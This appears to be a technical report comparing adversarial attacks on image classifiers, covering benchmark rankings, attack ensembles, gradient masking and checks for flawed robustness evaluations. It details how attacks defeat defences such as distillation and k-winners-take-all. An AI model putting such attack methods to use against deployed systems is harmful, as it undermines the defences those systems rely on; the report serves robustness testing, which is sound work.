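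This describes the winning attacks, but the benchmark didn't test either feature by removing it. The case for shrinking steps is the weaker of the two, because iterated FGSM and PGD, which ordinarily use a fixed step, came third and fourth in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On Stutz's network, the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack scored 95.2% in CleverHans, 88.6% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 81.3% in AdvLib, 77.0% in Foolbox and 44.8% in TorchAttacks.

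APGD shows a similar gap on ImageNet, where AdvLib's version scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original runs used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the ratio loss by default. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions performed about equally well on most of the CIFAR-10 networks.

The choice of software also affects running time. A threshold search works best when each image in a batch can have its own threshold, and only AdvLib supports this. On Wang's network, APGD's ℓ2 runs took 277 seconds with AdvLib and 709 seconds with the original code, and the scores were almost the same.

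Cinà and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new defences against different attacks from the ones they normally use. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short 2025 paper by most of the same researchers, repeats the main findings. It names DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently strong, along with σ-zero, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. It has no new experiments, so it doesn't add independent support for the ranking.

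### Why the Brendel–Bethge attack came near the bottom

Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack ranked last in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and second to last in ℓ2. On the undefended network in ℓ2, it averaged 634 forward passes and 0 backward passes per image. The attack needs a gradient for every step along the boundary, so on almost every image it took no such steps. Its low ranking therefore had little to do with how well it follows the boundary.

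Its success rate there was 5.4%, barely above the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. That share can be read from another failed run. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so its "success rate" of 5.2% is just the network's ordinary error rate. The same comparison works for the other networks:

| CIFAR-10 network | Wrong before any attack | Brendel–Bethge success, ℓ2 | Backward passes, ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge success, ℓ∞ | Backward passes, ℓ∞ |
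|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 | 7.7% | 17 |
| Certified defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 | 61.1% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained (Stutz) | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 | 92.0% | 634 |
| Adversarially trained (Wang) | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 | 10.9% | 23 |

AttackBench counts success here without any threshold. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image, so it succeeds by this measure as soon as it has a valid start. Its success rate therefore measures how often it found a start, not how close it came to the original image.

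Cinà and colleagues report that the original code crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified starting image. The results in the table come from Foolbox's version, but the same problem would explain them. The team attacked CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. If the search for a noisy starting image failed on 1% of images, about 72% of batches would contain at least one failure, and at 5% almost all of them would.

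Rony and colleagues left the Brendel–Bethge attack out of their ALMA tests because the official code kept crashing. They reported that when the attack did run, its median distances were worse than FAB's, but they published no figures.

The attack ran on most images only for Stutz's network, where it scored much better than on the others. It reached 90.7% in ℓ∞, compared with 99.0% for APGD, and 78.5% in ℓ2, compared with 97.9% for DDN. These scores include the images that had no starting point, which made up about 9% of the correctly classified images in ℓ∞ and about 20% in ℓ2. If those images scored zero and were otherwise typical, the attack would have scored between 98% and 100% on the rest in both norms, about the same as the best attacks.

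That estimate is rough, because AttackBench's published scores for failed runs don't always match the score's definition. The TorchAttacks run that made a single forward pass per image should have scored zero, but its listed ℓ2 score on the undefended network is 66.2%. This problem should hardly affect the leading attacks, because they succeeded on nearly every image.

Stutz's network is also a weak basis for judging an attack. When Scionis and colleagues tested a network by Stutz in 2026, its accuracy under attack was 0% at the usual thresholds in both norms. An attack's ability to find small perturbations for such a network is little evidence of how it would do on a more robust one.

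### Brendel–Bethge with reliable starts

The FMN paper by Pintor and colleagues gives a better comparison because it started the Brendel–Bethge attack from images of other classes. Wieland Brendel helped develop both attacks, so careless use of the older one is less likely.

The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every run had at least 1,000 forward passes. Brendel–Bethge ran 12 times per image, once for each combination of four trust-region sizes and three starts. FMN also ran 12 times per image, using six combinations of settings from both the original image and a misclassified one.

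The table gives median ℓ∞ distances for untargeted attacks. "Best" means the best run for each image, and "shared" means the same settings for all images.

| Network | Brendel–Bethge, best | FMN, best | Brendel–Bethge, shared | FMN, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.159 | 0.140 |
| MNIST, trained in ℓ∞ (Mądry) | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| MNIST, trained in ℓ2 (Rony) | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
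| MNIST, certified defence (Zhang) | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in ℓ∞ (Mądry) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in ℓ∞ (Carmon) | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in ℓ2 (Rony) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

With the best run for each image, the two attacks were nearly equal. With shared settings, FMN did clearly better on all three CIFAR-10 networks. Most testers don't have the computing budget for 12 runs per image, so the results with shared settings are closer to what they would see.

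Mądry's MNIST network was the clearest exception, since the Brendel–Bethge attack did better there under both conditions. Its lead of 0.009 in the best runs matters because the network's accuracy falls steeply in that range. When the attacks had to produce a chosen class, the lead grew to 0.034, with medians of 0.355 and 0.389.

Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may have slowed FMN's first steps on this network. An attack that starts from a misclassified image would avoid those regions. But half of FMN's runs also started from misclassified images, so the starting point can't fully explain the difference.

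Under the ℓ2 norm, FMN's best runs matched or beat Brendel–Bethge's on every network. The largest gap was on Zhang's certified network, where the medians were 0.94 for FMN and 1.61 for Brendel–Bethge.

Brendel–Bethge usually needed few forward passes to get close to its final distance. On Mądry's MNIST network in ℓ2, it came within 10% of that distance after an average of 24 passes, compared with 94 for FMN, 136 for DDN and 799 for Carlini–Wagner. On the three CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ2, Brendel–Bethge needed 22 or 23 passes, while DDN needed between 4 and 20. Each attack was measured against its own final distance, so a fast attack could still produce a poor result.

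Running FMN from both kinds of start could have isolated the effect of the starting point, since the rest of the attack stayed the same, but the paper doesn't report the two sets of runs separately. It says a misclassified start can greatly speed up FMN but gives no figures.

### Combining attacks within a budget

No single attack found the smallest perturbation for every image in AttackBench, so a tester may do better by splitting a computing budget among several attacks. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for choosing which attacks to combine. They began with seven minimum-distance attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDPGD and a new version of APGD that adjusts its threshold during a single run.

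Each run could use up to 1,000 passes. Attacks that allowed it were also run from five random starts and toward each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever run, or extension of a run, raised the average score most per extra pass. The procedure chose the runs using 17 defended networks, and the ensemble was tested on 13 others.

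With 12,000 passes per image, the procedure divided the budget like this:

| Norm | Attack | First run | Restarts | Runs toward chosen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 1,000 | – | 2,000 |
| | PDGD | 1,000 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| | APGD, ratio loss | 700 | 1,100 | – |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 1,000 | – | – |
| | PDPGD | 800 | 2,700 | – |
| | APGD, ratio loss | 700 | 3,600 | – |
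| | APGD, cross-entropy | 700 | 2,400 | 100 |

DDN leads AttackBench in ℓ2 but received no passes. Even a strong attack can be redundant in an ensemble, which benefits most from attacks that succeed where its other members do badly. In both norms, nearly three quarters of the budget went to repeating attacks from new starting points or toward particular classes.

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square, a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but not its gradients. With 12,000 passes, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 test networks in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

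These scores may slightly understate AutoAttack's performance. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten thresholds and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below one of these lines, the line makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

At the usual ℓ2 thresholds, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. At the usual ℓ∞ thresholds, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five networks, and AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack also used fewer passes, at most about 7,000 per image on any of these networks.

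The ensembles are easier to fit to a budget because the 8,000-pass and 12,000-pass versions include the 4,000-pass one. More passes never increase the measured distances, so a tester can reject a new network after 4,000 passes if it already looks less robust at every threshold than an older one did after 12,000.

These ensembles include no attack that must start from a misclassified image, because the original pool had none. The study therefore doesn't show that such attacks would be redundant. If one reached closer parts of the boundary that the seven attacks miss, adding it to the pool would lower the best known distances and reduce every ensemble's score.

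### Attacks that still lack an equal-budget test

Neither AttackBench nor the 2026 study includes LogBarrier or ProxLogBarrier, so the only published comparisons of these two attacks with others are by their developers, who did not give every attack the same limit on passes.

A limit of 2,000 passes would also put LogBarrier at a disadvantage at its published settings. The budget could run out by the end of round 5 in ℓ2 and round 1 in ℓ∞, long before λ has finished shrinking. A fair test would need shorter rounds and a faster reduction of λ, the kind of adjustment Cinà and colleagues made for Carlini–Wagner.

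AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so it also leaves out the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and other label-only attacks. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks later. Existing studies compare label-only attacks with each other at equal numbers of queries, but they don't measure how much a tester loses by using one instead of a gradient-based attack when gradients are available.

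With a budget of 2,000 passes, the gap in success rates between gradient-based and boundary-based attacks could be large, because the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump often need many thousands of queries. A benchmark with this budget would mostly measure how quickly these two attacks make early progress. It would need a much larger budget to show how close they can eventually get to the original image.

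## What happens when gradients are masked

Gradient masking makes a classifier's gradients useless to an attack without moving the decision boundary much. The classifier is about as easy to fool as before, but it looks robust because attacks that depend on those gradients fail. Label-only attacks still work because they don't use gradients. LogBarrier does use them, and has had mixed results on masked classifiers.

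### How a saturated softmax hides the gradient

Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides the results by their sum. At the original image, the two-pixel classifier's outputs are 2 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one, so the wrong class gets a probability of about 12%. Multiplying both outputs by 20 changes no labels and leaves the nearest boundary point 0.4 away, but it lowers the wrong class's probability at the original image to about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

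The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks along with that probability. It still points along (3, 4), and PGD doesn't use the gradient's length, so in exact arithmetic PGD would work as well as before. But in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the right class's probability rounds to exactly 1. Code that subtracts this number from 1 to get the wrong class's probability then computes a gradient of zero, but code that computes the wrong class's probability separately still gets the right direction. If the outputs are multiplied by 60, though, the wrong class's probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, which also rounds to zero in single precision.

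With a zero gradient, PGD never leaves its starting image, so a run from the original image fails at every threshold. A random start can help if it lands where the gradient is nonzero. With the cruder code and a scale of 20, that region extends about 0.17 from the boundary, so PGD works normally from (0.2, 0.2). Maximising the margin of the raw outputs also works, because its gradient is (60, 80) everywhere, in the same direction as before. Bisection from (1, 0) still ends at (2/3, 0) because it uses only labels.

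Masking can also come from a mathematically redundant step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence that applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. This equals y in exact arithmetic, but on a computer the step made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

### The distillation test

Defensive distillation was an early defence that saturated the softmax. It divides the network's outputs by a temperature T before the softmax. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature. The second network runs at T = 1 at test time, so its softmax inputs are scaled up by the training temperature and its probabilities saturate at 0 and 1.

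Defensive distillation seemed to work at first, cutting the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then applied the same kind of attack to the logits, and the success rate returned to almost 100%.

Brendel and colleagues used distilled networks in 2017 to test whether the Boundary Attack could get around masking. The table shows the median squared ℓ2 distance per input value, with the ordinary ℓ2 distance in brackets:

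| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 (5.74) | fails | 0.000025 (0.28) | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 (1.68) | 0.0042 (1.81) | 0.0000056 (0.13) | 0.000013 (0.20) |

On MNIST, distillation increased the Boundary Attack's distance by only 8%, so nearly all of the apparent robustness came from masking. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose by about half, although Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations as fairly similar on both datasets. The distilled network, which was trained separately, may really have had a more distant boundary, or the attack may have done worse on it. The test can't distinguish these explanations because FGSM was the only other attack used.

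### LogBarrier under masking

Finlay and colleagues claim that gradient masking doesn't impede LogBarrier. They tested this in ℓ∞ by saturating the softmax of their undefended networks, with a setting of 2 for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. They call this setting a temperature, but raising it pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing the decision boundary, so it acts like the factor of 20 in the two-pixel example.

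| Network and measure | LogBarrier, normal | LogBarrier, masked | Iterated FGSM, normal | Iterated FGSM, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success at 0.3 | 94.8% | 99.8% | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| MNIST, distance needed to fool 90% | 0.227 | 0.195 | 0.460 | failed |
| CIFAR-10, success at 8/255 | 98.7% | 54.4% | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10, distance needed to fool 90% | 0.0078 | 0.153 | 0.066 | failed |

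The claim holds on MNIST, where LogBarrier did slightly better on the masked network. Masking left the boundary unchanged, so its run on the unmasked network must have missed adversarial examples within a distance of 0.3 for at least 5% of the images.

The claim fails on CIFAR-10. Before masking, LogBarrier found adversarial examples within 8/255 for 987 of the 1,000 images. After masking, it found them for only 544, even though all the earlier examples still existed. The distance it needed to fool the network on 90% of the images became about 20 times as large. LogBarrier still beat iterated FGSM, but a tester who trusted its result would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

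The two tests used different networks and different strengths of masking, so the MNIST result doesn't show that LogBarrier would work at a setting of 20 in the other test.

Finlay and colleagues say LogBarrier resists gradient masking because its barrier term is weak far from the boundary. That explains how the attack can move an image to the boundary without useful gradients, but not how it finds the boundary point nearest to the original image, since that requires the margin's gradient.

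### Why scaling can weaken the barrier

The effect of scaling depends on whether the attack computes the margin from logits or from probabilities, which the LogBarrier paper doesn't specify. The explanation that follows was derived for this report and is not a published result.

Suppose the classifier multiplies its logits by s, and let m be the margin before scaling. If the attack uses logits, s cancels out and the push along the gradient of m keeps its strength of λ/m, so this kind of masking does not affect the attack.

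With probabilities and two classes, the margin is the wrong class's probability minus the right class's, which equals tanh(sm/2). The strength of the push becomes

λs / sinh(sm).

Very close to the boundary, this is almost the same as λ/m. Farther away, it falls exponentially. The table compares the two on the misclassified side of the two-pixel classifier's boundary, with λ = 0.1 and s = 20:

| Margin before scaling | Distance from the boundary | Push using logits | Push using probabilities |
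|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.000000008 |

The barrier now acts only in a thin layer about 0.02 wide. Outside it, the image moves straight toward the original. Doubling s halves the layer's width but doesn't change the attack's step size, so a step is more likely to jump over the layer and land on the correctly classified side. Backtracking then returns the image to the misclassified side without moving it toward the nearest boundary point. In the extreme case, the attack behaves as if it had no barrier and, from (1, 0), stops near (2/3, 0).

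The published results are consistent with a margin computed from probabilities. If the margin were computed from logits, scaling would leave every step unchanged, and the normal and masked runs would differ only in their random starts, which are unlikely to account for the 443 images lost on CIFAR-10. The pattern of successes on CIFAR-10 would also be expected if many images got stuck. LogBarrier fooled the masked network on 47.6% of images within 4/255, and doubling the threshold added only 6.8 percentage points.

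If the explanation is right, computing the margin from logits would restore LogBarrier's success rate on CIFAR-10. This is easy to test, but the paper does not test it.

### A network with jumps everywhere

A saturated softmax masks the gradient far from the decision boundary but not at the boundary, where the two leading classes have equal probabilities. Gradients are therefore most reliable near the boundary in this case, which favours attacks that work there, but this does not hold for a defence called k-winners-take-all.

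*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces a network's usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 3, 2.01, 2 and 1, the next layer receives 3, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third value to 2.02, the next layer receives 3, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead, and its output jumps because different weights now determine it.

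The jumps lie so close together that almost any small change to the image crosses one. Between jumps, the network is linear and has an ordinary gradient, but that gradient is valid only within a very small region.

Xiao and colleagues chose this design to defeat gradient-based attacks. With their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, they measured 13.1% accuracy after normal training and 50.7% after adversarial training. The same network with ordinary activations scored 0% and 43.6%, respectively.

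Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. The margin stayed nearly flat between jumps to new levels. The gradient gives only the slope of one nearly flat stretch, so it doesn't show the overall trend that an attack needs to follow.

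To find that trend, the attack averaged the gradients of 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of its 100 steps, using noise about as large as the threshold of 8/255. This took two million gradient computations per image. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with normal training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network with ordinary activations had kept 43.6%, so the defence had made adversarial training much less effective.

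### FAB fails where APGD succeeds

AttackBench includes a k-winners-take-all network for CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues report these optimality scores and success rates for it, with no distance threshold for success:

| Attack | ℓ2 score | ℓ2 success | ℓ∞ score | ℓ∞ success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| FMN (original code) | 83.7% | 100% | 81.1% | 100% |
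| FAB (AdvLib) | 1.2% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 0.9% | 100% | 0.9% | 91.8% |

FAB fooled the network on nearly every image, but almost always with perturbations far larger than necessary. The attack's code was not the cause, since the same version did well in ℓ2 on the other four CIFAR-10 networks.

The likely cause is how FAB and DeepFool choose their step length. Both estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the size of the margin by the size of its gradient. Suppose the two-pixel classifier's output rose mostly in jumps, so that its gradient between jumps was (0.03, 0.04) instead of (3, 4). The estimated ℓ2 distance from the original image would then be 40 instead of 0.4. APGD ignores the gradient's length and stays within the threshold, so one bad gradient can't send it far. FMN also normalises its gradient, which fits its much higher scores. The benchmark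 didn't test this explanation directly.

The benchmark compares attacks only with each other, so APGD's 95.8% doesn't prove that it came close to the true minimum distance. All of the attacks rely on gradients, and with 2,000 passes per image, none could average gradients on the scale that Tramèr and colleagues used. If the masking misdirected every attack, even the shortest distances they found are too large.

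These results also provide little evidence about attacks that must start from a misclassified image, because AttackBench has no usable data for any of them on this network. Brendel–Bethge, one of these attacks, treats the decision boundary as locally flat, as FAB does, but the tester could limit the resulting error by setting a small enough trust region.

The order was reversed on a defence by Mustafa and others that restricts how a network represents images internally. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that the PGD attack from the original evaluation left the network 32.32% accurate, while APGD left it 8.16% accurate and FAB 0.71%. A tester who had dropped FAB because it failed on k-winners-take-all would have missed the most effective of the three attacks.

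### How to check for masking

A tester whose PGD attack has a low success rate can run these checks:

1. Run a label-only attack on the same images. If it finds adversarial examples closer than PGD's, or finds them within the threshold where PGD failed, suspect masking.
2. Raise PGD's threshold until it succeeds on every image. If the success rate levels off below 100%, the attack isn't working.
3. Replace cross-entropy with the margin or the ratio loss, computed from logits. A large rise in the success rate points to a saturated softmax.
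4. Look at the gradients and the loss during a run. Gradients of zero suggest saturation, and a loss that keeps jumping even with small steps suggests a network like k-winners-take-all.

A label-only attack can also outperform PGD because PGD is poorly tuned, so the tester should try more steps and other step sizes before concluding that gradients are masked. If PGD does better, that is only weak evidence against masking, because the label-only attack may have run out of queries. Tramèr and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work well against k-winners-take-all, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they ran no experiment to confirm it.

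Transfer attacks, which build their examples on a different network, are a poor substitute for the label-only check. Xiao and colleagues relied on these attacks, which fooled k-winners-take-all less often than gradient-based attacks did. This seemed to rule out masking. Tramèr and colleagues reply that transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

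Raising the threshold catches only severe failures. Iterated FGSM fails this check on Finlay and colleagues' masked networks, which it never fooled on 90% of the images. But on k-winners-take-all, FAB nearly passes it in ℓ∞, with a success rate of 99.9% and a score of 0.6%. Plotting accuracy against the threshold for several attacks gives more information, because an attack that succeeds only at large distances has a curve far above the others. Xiao and colleagues published no such plot for their defence, and Tramèr and colleagues list this among the reasons its weakness was hard to spot.

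An attack that minimises ℓ2 distance should do clearly worse than a proper ℓ∞ attack when both must meet an ℓ∞ threshold. If their results are close, the ℓ∞ attack may be failing.

Changing the loss can't restore a gradient that vanishes inside the network. Brendel and colleagues mention a defence whose training pushed internal units onto the flat ends of their activation curves, where the gradient is close to zero. With a defence like that, or one that rounds values, the tester may have to change how the attack computes gradients. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced an attack that runs the real network forward but replaces the step that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. Xiao and colleagues knew of this method but saw no suitable approximation for k-winners-take-all, though averaging over noisy copies of the image worked without one.

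Some of this checking can be automatic. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a tool by Pintor and others that monitors gradient-based attacks for signs of failure, such as vanishing gradients.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues developed a more direct test, which checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. For each original image, it works like this:

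1. Draw many random images well inside the threshold, and one or more at exactly the threshold distance.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner images in one class and the images at the threshold in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this original image.
3. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the old one's.
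4. Run the attack on the new classifier. Every image at the threshold distance is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.
5. Try about as many random images as the attack made queries. If random search also succeeds, the test is too easy.

The test keeps most of the network and the range of its outputs, so it also keeps most sources of masking. It works for both label-only and gradient-based attacks.

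Zimmermann and colleagues tested the published evaluations of 13 defences by planting adversarial examples and checking whether each evaluation's attack found them at least 95% of the time. Eleven evaluations failed, including the one for k-winners-take-all. For one defence that nobody had broken, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. They traced this to an error in the code that let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to 1% or less.

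Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but was given the network's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images that were already misclassified. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

An attack that fails the test can still be useful. For four of the defences, later attacks greatly reduced the measured accuracy but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks may exist.
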